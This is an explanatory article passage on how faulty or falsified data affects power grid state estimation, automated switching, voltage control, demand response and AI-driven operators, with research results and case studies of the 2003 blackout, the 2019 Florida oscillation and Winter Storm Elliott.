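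An older version of that defence, which adds zeros instead of random values, caught 93% to 95%, so the random values made almost no difference. The attacker in these tests knew the original detector and its training data but not the added values, and the researchers left adaptive attacks for later work. The scores may therefore be high only because the attack was designed for a slightly different detector.

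### How scores change under stricter tests

Hoque and colleagues examined the testing problem. Their detector was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. They used a public dataset with recordings of normal operation and five kinds of cyberattack, and divided the recordings into 1,529 half-second windows. For each window, the detector received 22 values about voltages, currents and other physical measurements, and 12 about network traffic.

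They then trained and tested the same kind of model in four ways. The scores are F1 averaged over the six classes.

| How the researchers divided the data | Score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.96 |
| In blocks of consecutive windows | 0.93 |
| Training on earlier data and testing on the next block, repeated eight times | 0.88 |
| Training on the first 75% and testing on the last 25% | 0.80 |

Randomly dividing the windows between training and testing makes the test too easy, because two windows half a second apart are often nearly identical and the detector may already have trained on a near-copy of a test example. Keeping consecutive windows in the same set removes most of these copies. Testing only on later data also shows how the detector performs as conditions change, which is closer to how a control centre would use it. Scores in the eight repeated tests ranged from 0.77 to 0.97, so 0.80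 is low but within the normal range.

The other four models the researchers compared also did worse on later data. The model that made most use of the order of events scored highest when the data were divided randomly, at 0.99, but fell the most on later data, to 0.87. Among the four best models, scores on later data differed by only 0.03, which is less than the smallest drop among them. A published score may therefore depend more on how the researchers divided their data than on which model they chose.

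Even the lower scores may be too high. The dataset's creators recorded each kind of attack in a separate session, so a detector could learn to recognize the session rather than the attack. The number of data packets and their total size influenced the random forest most, and both could easily vary between sessions for reasons unrelated to an attack. Hoque and colleagues treat all their results on this dataset as an upper limit.

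They also used real network traffic from equipment that communicates over IEC 104, a standard protocol for sending telemetry and commands. The detector used only information about the messages, such as their number and type, not the measurements inside them. It caught 98% of attacks that blocked reports and 87% of those that replayed old messages. Its detection rates were 35%, 32% and 11% for three kinds of attack that altered values or impersonated a device.

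A simulation of the 14-bus system shows why. The researchers gave the detector different data and set its alarm level to flag about 5% of cases without false data. The table shows how often it detected each attack.

| Data used | Unusual message traffic | False readings that disagree | False readings that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | 100% | 6% | 6% |
| Residuals | 6% | 99% | 7% |
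| Both | 100% | 100% | 6% |

A detection rate of 6% or 7% is no better than chance, since the detector also flagged about 6% of uncorrupted data. A better model can't find an attack that leaves no trace in the data. Combining the two sources exposed the attacks that either could expose alone, but not false readings that fit the physical model and arrived in an otherwise normal stream of messages.

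### Comparing the estimate with past behaviour

Hoque and colleagues tried to catch false readings that agree with one another by comparing the estimated state with the grid's normal behaviour. One test predicted the next state and checked for sudden departures from the prediction. Another learned which combinations of voltages and angles normally occur together. For example, if demand in two neighbouring suburbs almost always rises together, a large rise in one alone would look odd even if both readings were within their normal ranges.

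Both tests caught fast changes, but slow ones were harder for the forecast-based test because it gradually began to treat the false values as normal. The table gives the share of simulated attacks each test caught at the two slowest speeds, with 50 attacks at each speed.

| System | Speed of false change | Forecast-based test | Normal-combinations test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-bus | Second slowest | 60% | 100% |
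| 14-bus | Slowest | 10% | 100% |
| 118-bus | Second slowest | 82% | 100% |
| 118-bus | Slowest | 14% | 48% |

The normal-combinations test improves on the residual test, which caught none of these attacks. But its record was perfect only on the smaller system, not the larger one, and real transmission grids can have thousands of buses. The simulated demand was also fairly regular. On a real grid, a new data centre or an unusual storm could create genuine combinations that are new to the test. The researchers did not test an attacker who coordinates changes at many buses to imitate normal behaviour.

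### Machine learning as a replacement for the estimator

A learned model can also replace the classical calculation. Developers train it on pairs of readings and known states, usually from simulations, so that it can estimate the grid's state directly from readings. This is fast, and it can be attractive on local networks with too few meters for the classical method, because the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training data.

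Training on good data doesn't prepare a model for bad data. In the three-meter example, the classical method gives equal meters equal weights, but a learned model might give them weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. When all three readings are sound, the learned model's typical error is about 0.8 MW, against 0.6 MW for equal weights, and few people would notice the difference on a flow of 100 MW. But with readings of 130, 101 and 99 MW, the learned model's estimate is 124 MW, while the classical average is 110 MW.

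The classical method also produces residuals and an alarm, whereas a learned model may give only its estimate. Developers can fix this by using the physical network model to calculate what each meter should read if the estimate is right, then comparing those values with the actual readings. This restores the ordinary test for bad data, which can still miss false readings that are consistent with one another. A learned estimator that relies on past patterns can also fail after the network's layout changes, much as the raw-measurement detector did.

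### Why simulated results may not carry over to a real grid

In most of these experiments, the researchers used the same network model to create the readings and to check them. A real control centre's model contains errors in line properties and switch positions, so accurate readings fit it less well. To avoid constant false alarms, operators may have to set a higher alarm threshold, which would let more false data go undetected.

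Simulations also tend to use meter errors that are independent of one another. When Liu, Wu and Liu gave neighbouring meters related errors, the score of a test based on J fell from about 0.96 to 0.64. Related errors can easily arise in practice because control centres collect readings one after another. If a power plant raises its output by 20 MW a minute, two readings taken six seconds apart will differ by 2 MW even if the meters are accurate.

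Attacks are also far more common in test data than they would be on a grid. Half of Riya and colleagues' 40,000 examples contained false data. In the tests on real network traffic, Hoque and colleagues' detector flagged 2.4% of normal two-minute windows, or about six false alarms in an eight-hour shift. If one window in 10,000 contained an attack, or roughly one every two weeks, and the detector caught 98% of them, it would still raise about 240 false alarms for each real one. Operators would probably stop investigating the alarms.

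## What can go wrong when software switches equipment without waiting for a person?

Automatic switching can overload a line even when every meter is right, because an accurate reading can still be the wrong one to base a decision on. In a simulated outage, this mistake pushed a line to 105% of its capacity. False readings can do more damage. In one experiment, they made a learned controller break voltage limits eight times as often as usual. Limits on the software's actions reduce the harm from many bad decisions, but a limit calculated from the same bad data may not help.

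### Restoring supply after a fault

A local line usually gets its power from a substation at one end. Switches that normally stay open connect it to neighbouring lines, which can supply some of its customers in an emergency. *Defining a Use Case for the ADMS Test Bed* (Pratt, Padullaparti and colleagues, 2021) divides automatic restoration into four steps. The software detects a fault, locates the damaged stretch between two remotely controlled switches, opens those switches to isolate it, and reconnects the undamaged parts to another source.

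Each step needs different data. According to Oracle's software manual *Fault Location, Isolation and Service Restoration (FLISR)*, the process starts with a signal that a recloser has stopped trying to restore the line. Fault indicators along the line then show where the fault current flowed. To check a switching plan, the software calculates power flows using the load from just before the outage.

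Automatic restoration cut the number of customers interrupted by up to 45% and the total minutes of interruption by up to 51% in a 2014 US Department of Energy study of five utilities, cited by the trade magazine T&D World.

A single faulty indicator can also spread an outage. Suppose power flows from a substation past switch A and then switch B, and a tree brings down the wire between them. Fault current passes A but not B, so the software should open both switches and supply the customers beyond B from a neighbouring line. If the indicator at A fails to report the current, the software will place the fault between the substation and A. It will open only A and supply everything beyond it from the neighbouring line, including the broken wire. That line's breaker will then trip, cutting off customers who were not affected by the original outage.

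### An overload with no false data

Rooftop solar can cause a bad decision with no faulty equipment at all. Suppose a neighbouring line has a limit of 10 megavolt-amperes (MVA), a unit of electrical load that is close enough to a megawatt for this example. The line already carries 6 MVA. The section that needs power has customers using 5 MVA, but before the outage their solar panels supplied 2 MVA, so the meter on the line showed only 3. The software calculates:

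Expected load = 6 + 3 = 9 MVA

That is below the limit, so the software closes the switch. But the panels shut down during the outage and don't restart immediately:

Actual load = 6 + 5 = 11 MVA

Hauber, Wachter and colleagues (2025), in *Considerations for Automatic Outage Restoration in Distribution Systems With Distributed Energy Resources*, give the default timing in IEEE 1547, the standard for connecting local generation. A generator waits 300 seconds after power returns, then raises its output steadily over another 300. In this example, the load changes as follows:

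| Time after switching | Solar output | Load on the neighbouring line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 minutes | 0 MVA | 11 MVA |
| 7.5 minutes | 1 MVA | 10 MVA |
| 10 minutes | 2 MVA | 9 MVA |

The line is overloaded for seven and a half minutes. With the slowest settings the standard allows (a 600-second wait and a 1,000-second rise), the overload lasts more than 18 minutes. Many lines can tolerate a 10% overload for that long because they heat up slowly, but a line that is already hot has less margin.

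The reading of 3 MVA was correct, but it measured the section's net load. The software needed the amount that the section's customers would draw without their solar panels. With that figure, it could have reconnected 4 MVA of customers and left the other 1 MVA disconnected until repairs were made.

Hauber and colleagues at the utility Evergy and the equipment maker Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories tested this problem by connecting automatic restoration software to a simulated network with four lines and 153 local generators. Customers were using 60% of the installed load of 63 MVA, and the generators were running at their full 22 MVA, so local generation covered more than half of consumption. For each case, the software planned the restoration once from measured demand and once from actual consumption.

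| Return of local generation | Data used for the plan | Highest line loading | Lowest voltage (% of nominal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No local generation | Either | 105% | 90% |
| Within 1 second | Measured demand | 85% | 89% |
| Within 1 second | Actual consumption | 72% | 93% |
| Default timing | Measured demand | 105% | 85% |
| Default timing | Actual consumption | 79% | 92% |

The slowest timing gave the same peaks as the default, but they lasted longer.

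When the software used measured demand, it reconnected every undamaged section to a single neighbouring line. It left some sections without power when it used actual consumption instead, because that line could not carry them. This second plan was safer, but it reconnected 30 of the 58 generators that had lost their connection, compared with 54 under the riskier plan, and customers in the disconnected sections also had to wait.

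Low voltage also prolonged the problem. Generators in the test could restart only where voltage was at least 88% of nominal, and it had fallen to 85% in places. Some therefore had to wait for others to start and raise the voltage. With the default timing, full recovery took about 21 minutes instead of 10.

In the case without local generation, the software had accurate consumption data and still chose a plan that loaded a line to 105%, so its capacity check was not strict to begin with. The simulation also left out voltage regulators and capacitor banks, which Hauber and colleagues say could have raised the voltage sooner. In the test, the software clearly chose a worse plan when it used measured demand instead of actual consumption, but a real network might have recovered faster.

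This weakness may be common. Utkarsh, Liu and Ding write in *Distributed Energy Resource-Cognizant Upgrade Paths to the Traditional Restoration Strategy of Utilities* that utilities' automatic restoration does not account for what local generators and flexible customers can contribute. Pratt and colleagues also warn that preset switching rules may no longer suit lines with local generation.

### Controlling voltage

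Voltage falls along a line as customers draw power and rises where solar panels feed power in. Utilities try to keep it close to its nominal value, typically within 5% in the United States. Control software collects voltage readings, estimates conditions at points without meters, and chooses settings for the equipment that raises or lowers voltage. The equipment applies those settings, and the software repeats the cycle with new readings.

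In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang (2026) model four kinds of equipment. Voltage regulators adjust the voltage in small steps, capacitor banks switch on or off, and batteries charge or discharge. Smart inverters can supply or absorb reactive power, the part of the electrical flow that helps hold voltage up but does no useful work. The software looks for settings that keep voltage near its nominal value while losing little energy in the wires.

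A false reading can move good voltages out of range. Suppose customers near the substation receive 103% of nominal voltage and those at the far end receive 97%, both acceptable. A faulty meter at the far end reports 93%. A simple controller that uses only this meter will raise the voltage until the reading reaches at least 95%. Each step adds 0.625 percentage points, so the regulator moves up four steps, or 2.5 points. The far end now receives 99.5%, but customers near the substation receive 105.5%, which is above the limit.

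Software that also uses readings from near the substation could avoid this mistake, but only where the utility has meters there. The trade publication NS Energy reports that the German utility Stadtwerk am See and its research partners developed prototype AI controllers for local networks and tested them in simulations with data from an industrial estate. The utility's head of grid operation, Jan Etzel, said the approach depended on installing many more measuring devices.

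### Coordinating batteries, vehicles and flexible demand

Software can also balance a network by changing when customers use electricity. A coordinator collects data such as how full each battery is and when each owner needs their car. It combines this with forecasts of prices or net load, sets a schedule, and sends commands or price signals to the devices. Meter readings then show whether the devices responded.

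A wrong battery reading can leave the coordinator short of power later. If a 40 MWh battery appears half full, the coordinator can schedule it to deliver 10 MW for two hours. If the battery is actually a quarter full, it will run out after one hour, and another source will have to supply the 10 MW for the second hour.

Coordinating many small devices can also make them draw power at the same time. Suppose 200,000 electric cars each charge for an hour at 7 kW. If a fifth of them charge in each of five hours, they add 280 MW in each hour. If the software starts them all in the hour with the lowest forecast price, they add 1,400 MW at once. This can happen even when the forecast is correct, and a false forecast could move the peak to an hour when the grid is already short of power.

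RAND, a US research organization, also found benefits when it modelled a bitterly cold week in Europe. In the model, AI control of heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10%. Moving demand to cheaper hours had little effect on prices, but it improved reserves and prevented sharp swings in demand.

*Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (Kortmann and Cramer, 2026) examines what altered data would cost factories that schedule production around electricity prices. A neural network predicted the next day's hourly German electricity prices from the previous day's prices and forecasts of demand, wind and solar output. Scheduling software then moved production to the hours with the lowest predicted prices, within each plant's limits on output and storage.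 The simulated attacker had complete knowledge of the price forecasting model and altered its inputs.

The researchers compared an attack that made the price forecast as wrong as possible with a "mirror" attack that tried to make expensive hours look cheap and cheap hours look expensive. The mirror attack caused smaller forecast errors but cost the plants more. For example, suppose electricity costs €50 at night and €100 in the evening. Adding €40 to both forecasts doesn't change which hours look cheaper, so the plant still runs at night. Forecasts of €80 at night and €70 in the evening are each wrong by only €30, but they cause the plant to run in the evening, when electricity is more expensive.

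The table shows how much four electrolysis plants would have saved in November 2024 by following prices instead of running at a constant rate, and how much the mirror attack would have added to their costs. The small changes were about a tenth of the inputs' normal variation (one standard deviation), which Kortmann and Cramer judged to be the most a person could miss. The large changes were five times as big and easy to spot.

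| Plant | Savings without an attack | Added cost, small changes | Added cost, large changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 | €2,900 | €60,400 |
| Chlorine | €9,000 | €600 | €8,000 |
| Aluminium | €305,000 | €16,800 | €401,500 |
| Hydrogen | €896,000 | €40,900 | €785,500 |

With small changes, all four plants kept more than 90% of their savings. Under the large changes, only the aluminium plant would have done better to ignore prices. In a separate test of a single plant with adjustable flexibility, more flexibility increased losses in euros but hardly changed the share of savings lost to small attacks. The mirror attack worked better in winter than in summer, when solar output makes the daily price pattern harder to reverse.

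These results are reassuring for the factories, although Kortmann and Cramer acknowledge that a more sophisticated attack might cost more. They don't show whether flexible demand makes the grid more vulnerable, because the study measured only the plants' costs. The simulated hydrogen plant could raise its demand from 100 to 125 MW, which hardly matters on a national grid. But forty such plants following the same false forecast could add 1,000 MW in an hour when power was scarce.

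### Controllers that learn by trial and error

Researchers are also testing controllers that learn through reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions in a simulation and receives a score for each result. Chung and Zhang's voltage controller trained on 9,000 simulated days, choosing new settings every hour. It lost points for poor voltage, wasted energy and excessive use of the equipment. From these scores it learned to estimate the value of each possible action:

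Value of an action = score for this hour + 0.995 × value of the best action in the next hour

The controller then chooses the action with the highest estimated value. When two actions have nearly equal values, a small change in the readings can reverse their ranking, even if one action would move a regulator much further than the other.

To test this weakness, Chung and Zhang altered the voltage readings that the trained controller received. One attack calculated a harmful change in a single step, while the other refined its change over 20 steps. The violation totals below count every case of voltage outside the permitted range during the test, which covered about 1,200 hours, judging by the averages.

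| | Correct readings | Single-step attack | 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total voltage violations | 650 | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| Average violations per hour | 0.54 | 2.50 | 4.53 |
| Score (higher is better) | −7.11 | −23.34 | −19.96 |

The 20-step attack caused nearly twice as many voltage violations as the single-step attack, and more than eight times as many as occurred with correct readings. Yet the single-step attack reduced the score more, because the score also counts energy losses and equipment use. An operator who monitored only the score would wrongly conclude that the single-step attack did more harm to voltage.

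The test was severe because the attacker knew everything about the controller and could change each voltage reading by up to 10% of its nominal value, twice the usual distance between nominal voltage and the limit. A check for implausible readings might catch some of these changes. Even with correct readings, the controller averaged one violation about every two hours. Chung and Zhang report that a controller trained on altered readings kept voltage stable under attack.

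Researchers have trained controllers to relieve overloaded transmission lines by changing how equipment connects at substations. Many use Grid2Op, a simulator developed for a series of competitions. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) uses a 14-bus network with 1,004 scenarios, each with 8,064 five-minute steps, or about 77 years of simulated operation in total. An opponent program can make the task harder by disconnecting lines at random.

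*Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey that includes its own experiments, confirms that current controllers struggle even against this opponent and says that a significant gap remains between the simulated networks and real grids. But when the opponent disconnects a line, the controller still receives correct data about the outage, so training against it doesn't teach the controller what to do when the data shows a line as disconnected while it is still in service.

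*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) comes closer to testing bad data. It adds a program that perturbs a controller on the 14-bus system, then maps which values for generation, demand and line flows are most vulnerable. Such a map could help a utility decide which measurements to protect first.

Language models have less direct control. California ISO, the state's grid operator, is piloting one that helps staff check requests for planned maintenance, according to its *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*. It describes the software as a prototype that still has to meet its performance targets. The software doesn't operate switches, but a mistake in a maintenance schedule could lead other software to treat an out-of-service line as available.

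### Action limits and backup controllers

Utilities can limit the harm from a bad decision by putting a simpler program between the controller and the equipment. This program checks each setting from the controller against fixed limits. If a setting fails the check, the equipment keeps its previous setting or follows a basic local rule.

The voltage regulators in Chung and Zhang's model have 16 steps in each direction, so a single bad decision could change voltage by up to 20% of nominal. If a hard limit allows only two steps an hour, the same decision changes voltage by 1.25%. The controller's score includes a penalty for excessive equipment use, but this is much weaker protection because the controller will still make a large change if it expects a large enough benefit.

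A limit on each action doesn't stop a series of bad actions. If the false reading persists for four hours, the regulator can move eight steps and change voltage by 5%, enough to move a customer's supply from nominal voltage to the edge of the permitted range. The limit gives staff time to notice the error, but it also slows the response to a real voltage problem.

Unlike a limit of two steps an hour, many limits can be checked only with data about the grid. In the restoration example, the software checked its plan against the 10 MVA limit but still overloaded the line, because it used a load of 3 MVA when the real load would be 5 MVA. A second program that repeated the check with the same reading would also have approved the plan.

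A more cautious check could add the section's full solar capacity to its measured demand, as if all the panels were off. With 2 MVA of solar, the total would be 6 + 3 + 2 = 11 MVA, and the software would reject the plan. But at night the panels produce nothing, so a measured demand of 3.5 MVA is the section's full consumption. The line could safely carry the resulting 9.5 MVA, but the cautious check would calculate 11.5 MVA and leave customers without power unnecessarily. The software could use the time of day to correct for this, but batteries are harder to account for because they may be charging or discharging at any hour.

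Hauber and colleagues prefer separate meters for at least the largest local generators, so that the software can calculate consumption directly. They acknowledge that the meters and communications would be expensive. The utility would also need a way to tell when those meters were wrong.

A backup controller that uses only measurements from its own location is not directly affected by false data from elsewhere on the network. Chung and Zhang describe an earlier scheme in which a central program normally chooses voltage settings, but the equipment switches to local settings if the system is compromised. However, the switch happens only if the problem is detected, and false readings that are consistent with one another may go unnoticed. Local control is also less efficient, because each device responds to its own voltage without coordinating with the others.

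Relays provide a last layer of protection. If the neighbouring line in the restoration example became dangerously overloaded, its relay would disconnect it. This would protect the line, but customers using 11 MVA would lose power, compared with 5 MVA in the original outage.

People can also override the software. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) lists manual control during a malfunction among the features a tool needs before control-room staff will accept it. But automatic restoration often finishes within a minute or two, so staff would usually correct a bad decision only after it had taken effect.

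### When many operators use AI

Knowing the limits on one controller isn't enough to predict what happens when many act on the same grid. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) studied this in a RAND working paper, *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, using a simplified economic model in which some operators decide how much power to generate and others decide how much demand to serve. In the model, the operators' combined performance falls when costs rise or supply and demand don't match.

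In each of 1,000 steps, the model selects one operator at random to make a new choice. Communication failures can prevent an operator from changing its choice. Otherwise it usually picks an option with a high payoff, but sometimes picks a worse one. The probability follows a standard formula:

Probability of an option ∝ exp(T × payoff)

A higher T makes an operator more likely to pick the best option. With two options and T = 1, an operator picks the option whose payoff is 3 points lower about once in 21 times.

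The researchers tested four advantages that AI might give an operator: considering more options, acting more often, losing communications less often, and picking the best option more reliably. They gave AI to between one and twelve operators of each type and ran 50 simulations for each setting.

Only the ability to consider more options caused the problem that RAND later publicized. Operators without AI could make only small changes to their current output or demand, while those with AI could choose any option in their range. With a few AI users, performance improved and stayed high. With more, it improved faster, but a growing number of simulations then dropped to a much worse result and stayed there. (The paper is inconsistent about whether the stable case had three or six AI users of each type.)

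The drop happened because AI users occasionally made very large mistakes. If an operator can change its output by at most 10 MW, a mistake can cause only a small imbalance, which the next operator can correct. If the limit is 200 MW, a mistake can cause an imbalance that takes many small corrections to fix, and another operator may make a mistake in the meantime.

When Tapia and colleagues also limited AI users to small changes, performance stabilized at about −970,000 on the model's scale, where values near zero are best. That was much better than the −4.5 million of the worst simulations, but much worse than the average of about −15,000 with few AI users and no such limit. The researchers suggest that a wider limit might give better results. They recommend human oversight or keeping AI out of critical positions.

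The model is weak evidence about AI itself. Tapia and colleagues started from an earlier version in which every operator could choose from its full range, and they found the same drops in performance when they reran it. They then represented people by restricting some operators to small changes. The result therefore depends on the assumption that people make small changes and AI makes large ones, and a cautious AI system would count as a person in this model.

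RAND's public summary also says that operators without AI struggle to make sense of the others' unexpected moves, which the model doesn't show. Their problem in the model is that they can't make large enough changes to compensate. The working paper has not gone through peer review, and Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the results of the original model.

None of the simulations included corrupted data, and the bad choices happened by chance. Operators who relied on the same false forecast could make similar mistakes at the same time. The next operator to act would then be more likely to add to the imbalance than to correct it.

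## Has corrupted data caused blackouts?

Corrupted data contributed to the North American blackout of August 2003, which hit an area with about 50 million people. The bad data helped keep operators from seeing trouble that had already begun, though investigators mainly blamed people and organizations. In January 2019, a false measurement at one Florida power plant disturbed the whole eastern grid without causing a blackout. In December 2022, demand forecasts were about 10% too low during a winter storm that led to record load shedding in the eastern United States, but failed power plants were the main cause.

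Bad data is rarely the only thing that goes wrong in a blackout. For example, a line may fail because a tree touches it, operators may miss the failure because their data is wrong, and relays may then disconnect other lines that have become overloaded. The tree triggers the blackout, and the bad data takes away the operators' chance to respond.

### The blackout of August 2003

A few minutes after 16:00 Eastern time on 14 August 2003, power failed across parts of eight US states and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003) put the affected demand at 61,800 MW. Parts of the United States had no power for two days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

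The data problem began at 12:15, almost four hours before the blackout, when inaccurate input data made MISO's state estimator ineffective, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force. The software did not have the correct status of a transmission line, so the readings from the grid no longer matched its model.

One wrong line status can do this. Suppose two identical lines carry 300 MW each and one fails, leaving the other with the full 600 MW. If the model still shows both lines in service, it will divide the flow equally between them, and the correct readings of 600 MW and 0 MW will look as if they came from two faulty meters.

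At 13:31, Eastlake 5, a generating unit belonging to the Ohio utility FirstEnergy, shut down automatically. Shortly after 14:14, the alarm and logging system in FirstEnergy's control room failed, and it did not work again until after the blackout. Operators who hear no alarms can easily assume that the grid is healthy, because a working alarm system is also silent when nothing is wrong.

The two failures affected different people. A coordinator such as MISO uses state estimation to help work out what would happen if another line failed, while a utility's staff learn from alarms what has already failed. If both systems had been working, either organization might have noticed the danger and warned the other.

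In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), NERC blamed the blackout on decisions and failures to act, including poor management of the trees near power lines, rather than on events such as "the alarm processor failed" or a tree touching a line. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) also concluded that people could have prevented the blackout, and it called for mandatory reliability rules with substantial penalties.

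That is a fair way to assign responsibility, but it doesn't settle how much the bad data mattered. FirstEnergy's alarms failed nearly two hours before the blackout. With working alarms, its operators would probably have had time to disconnect some customers and reduce the load on the remaining lines, though it is less certain that they would have done so. Once the cascade began, it no longer depended on bad data, because relays disconnect overloaded lines using their own local measurements.

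### The Florida oscillation of January 2019

Before dawn on 11 January 2019, the output of a steam turbine in Florida swung up and down by about 200 MW every four seconds for 18 minutes. NERC's *Eastern Interconnection Oscillation Disturbance* (2019) traced the swings to a bad connection in a cabinet at the plant.

The connection belonged to a potential transformer, a device that reduces a generator's high voltage to a level that instruments can measure. The turbine's control system used the reduced voltage to calculate the generator's power output. When the connection failed, the calculated output fell far below the real output.

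The control system compared the steam power entering the turbine with the electrical power leaving the generator, and closed a set of steam valves whenever the two differed by more than 20%. This was a safeguard for when a generator suddenly loses its connection to the grid. The generator then stops resisting the turbine, and the steam can spin the turbine dangerously fast.

Losing one connection can cause an error larger than that limit. Suppose a generator produces 300 MW, divided equally among the three phases of its alternating current. If the voltage reading for one phase drops to zero, the calculated output drops to 200 MW, which is 33% too low.

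Closing the valves cut the turbine's real output, and the apparent imbalance disappeared because both figures were now close to zero. After a short delay, the controls reopened the valves and output rose. The false reading then showed another imbalance, so the valves closed again.

Generators on a large grid tend to swing slightly against one another at certain natural frequencies, and one of these in the eastern grid is about one swing every four seconds. The oscillation spread because the turbine was pushing the grid at nearly that rate, which reinforced the swings. Power flows as far away as New England moved by about 50 MW. The effect could have been larger, but the grid's swings at this frequency die away quickly when nothing keeps pushing them.

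Three separate devices calculated the plant's output, and its control system required two of them to agree, to guard against a bad measurement. But all three took their voltage from the same transformer, so they agreed on the same wrong value. In the state estimation example, the three meters that read 30 MW too high also passed their test because their errors were consistent with each other.

The plant's protective relays used different transformers and detected no problem with the voltage. If the control system had compared its voltage reading with theirs, it could have found the fault.

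Staff at the plant received several alarms but could not see the one that would have shown why the valves were moving. They looked for the cause, failed to regain control of the turbine, and shut it down by hand.

Reliability coordinators elsewhere noticed the oscillation fairly quickly but didn't know where it came from. Their shared hotline was out of order, so they phoned each other one at a time and passed on some wrong information. Operators took several generators off automatic generation control, which did not help. By the end, several balancing authorities were considering shutting down larger generators for safety, which could have caused a power shortage. Nobody confirmed the source until several hours after the oscillation stopped.

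The plant had recorded odd spikes in its output every few weeks since August 2018, but they were too rare to seem serious. NERC thinks the connection was probably already failing but had not yet lowered the reading enough to keep triggering the valves. In the 300 MW example, if one phase reads 70 MW instead of 100 MW, the total is only 10% too low and the controls do nothing.

Of the events discussed here, this is the clearest case of a false measurement causing automatic equipment to do the wrong thing. The controls followed fixed rules, and the fault was accidental. NERC recommended that turbine controls never depend on a single measurement, and that designers consider having a turbine shut down if this kind of alarm persists.

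### The low forecasts of December 2022

Winter Storm Elliott crossed the central and eastern United States between 21 and 26 December 2022. In Chattanooga, Tennessee, the temperature fell from 49 °F to 7 °F (9 °C to −14 °C). Six grid operators and utilities disconnected customers at different times, shedding more than 5,400 MW of load in total. FERC and NERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023) calls this the largest controlled load shedding in the history of the eastern grid.

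The table shows the load shedding on the morning of 24 December. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is a federal power company, and the others are utilities in the Carolinas.

| Operator | Most demand disconnected | Time until the order to restore all customers |
|---|---|---|
| TVA | about 3,200 MW | 5 hours 39 minutes |
| Duke Energy Carolinas | 1,000 MW | 3 hours 33 minutes |
| Duke Energy Progress | 961 MW | 2 hours 18 minutes (all restored) |
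| Dominion Energy South Carolina | about 95 MW | 9 minutes (all restored) |
| Santee Cooper | 86 MW | about 15 minutes |

FERC and NERC studied 64 forecasts of peak demand for 23 and 24 December, which eight operators had made one to four days ahead. Only eight of the forecasts were too high. The average error was 11.25% for 23 December and 8.51% for 24 December, while many of the operators normally aim for 3% or less. Forecasts generally improved as the storm approached.

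Wrong weather forecasts explain part of the error. ERCOT's *December 2022 Cold Weather Operations Public Report* (2023) describes weather forecasts that changed significantly from one run to the next and were wrong about the cold front's timing and strength. These changes carried over into the demand forecast.

But better weather data would not have fixed the problem. When some operators reran their models after the storm using the actual temperatures (a test called a backcast), the demand forecasts were still wrong.

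Most of the operators had trained their models on only three years of data, which included few or no days like these. For one operator, the cold was three standard deviations below a normal December low. The storm also fell on a holiday weekend, but demand didn't drop as it usually does then. Backup heaters in homes with heat pumps added to the peak. FERC and NERC report that these homes can use four times as much electricity per hour at −10 °F (−23 °C) as at freezing point.

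Much of the error therefore came from distribution shift rather than corrupted data.

### Did the low forecasts cause the outages?

The size of an operator's forecast error did not reliably predict whether its customers lost power. PJM's officials said their models had underestimated peak demand by about 10%, Utility Dive reported, yet PJM did not have to disconnect anyone. According to one analyst, peak demand in Texas was 13,000 MW above forecast, but the state avoided a disaster like the one in February 2021.

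Santee Cooper and the Kentucky utility LG&E/KU had the most accurate forecasts for 24 December because they had added a margin for error. Both still had to disconnect customers during the storm. The Kentucky Public Service Commission (2023) cited reports that attributed LG&E/KU's rolling blackouts to unavailable power plants, reduced imports and the withdrawal of shared emergency capacity. The Commission did not list a wrong demand forecast among those causes.

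Plant failures were much larger than forecast errors. At the worst moment, 90,500 MW of capacity was unexpectedly unavailable across the eastern grid, compared with 61,300 MW in the worst of four earlier cold-weather events since 2011 (FERC and NERC, 2023). ScottMadden's *Winter Storm Elliott* reports that PJM's demand forecast was 8,000 MW too low. PJM had about 47,000 MW of generation unavailable, nearly six times as much.

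There is stronger evidence that forecasting errors contributed to Duke Energy's blackouts, which affected about 500,000 customers in North and South Carolina. According to Maryland Matters' *A year after devastating winter storm, power plant problems ‘still likely’*, a South Carolina state office found that Duke had significantly underestimated demand and failed to update its forecasts. The office also found that Duke had not adjusted its supply plans and had suffered plant and software failures. ScottMadden put Duke Energy Carolinas' forecast error at around 10%.

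A low forecast can also make plant failures worse by delaying unit commitment. Many gas plants had not arranged fuel in advance, and by the time they were told to run, they could not get any gas. A higher forecast might have put some of them on the schedule early enough to buy fuel, although frozen wells and equipment would still have limited the supply.

### Wrong information about power plants

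Some of the most harmful data during Elliott was about the power plants. The day before, PJM believed it had more than enough generation. It then lost over 16,000 MW of the generation it had scheduled in its day-ahead market and had to find replacements using information that other plants' owners had submitted.

Much of that information was out of date. In its review of the storm, PJM found that only 37 of its 578 gas-fired generators had reported needing more notice than usual on 23 December, even though pipeline restrictions and fuel shortages affected many more. For 92% of the plant outages, PJM received less than an hour's notice or heard only after the plant had failed.

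Suppose a 500 MW gas plant is listed as able to start in one hour, but it has to order its gas a day ahead. The operator's software will count it as 500 MW of available reserve. The operator will discover the mistake only when it calls on the plant, and by then it may be too late to start another.

The temperature limits were unreliable too. Over 75% of the generating units that failed because of freezing did so at temperatures above the minimum operating temperature their owners had documented. PJM also overestimated how much it could reduce demand by calling on customers who had agreed to use less. It first thought these measures had saved 7,400 MW, but later found they had saved about 3,500 MW.

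These errors were corrupted input too, and they affected unit commitment directly, so even a perfect demand forecast would not have corrected them.

Faulty instruments may also have caused some of the plant outages. According to the American Public Power Association, TVA's report found that the storm affected 38 of its 232 generating units, mostly because instruments froze. A frozen instrument can send a false reading that makes a working plant shut down, but the figure of 38 doesn't show how often this happened.

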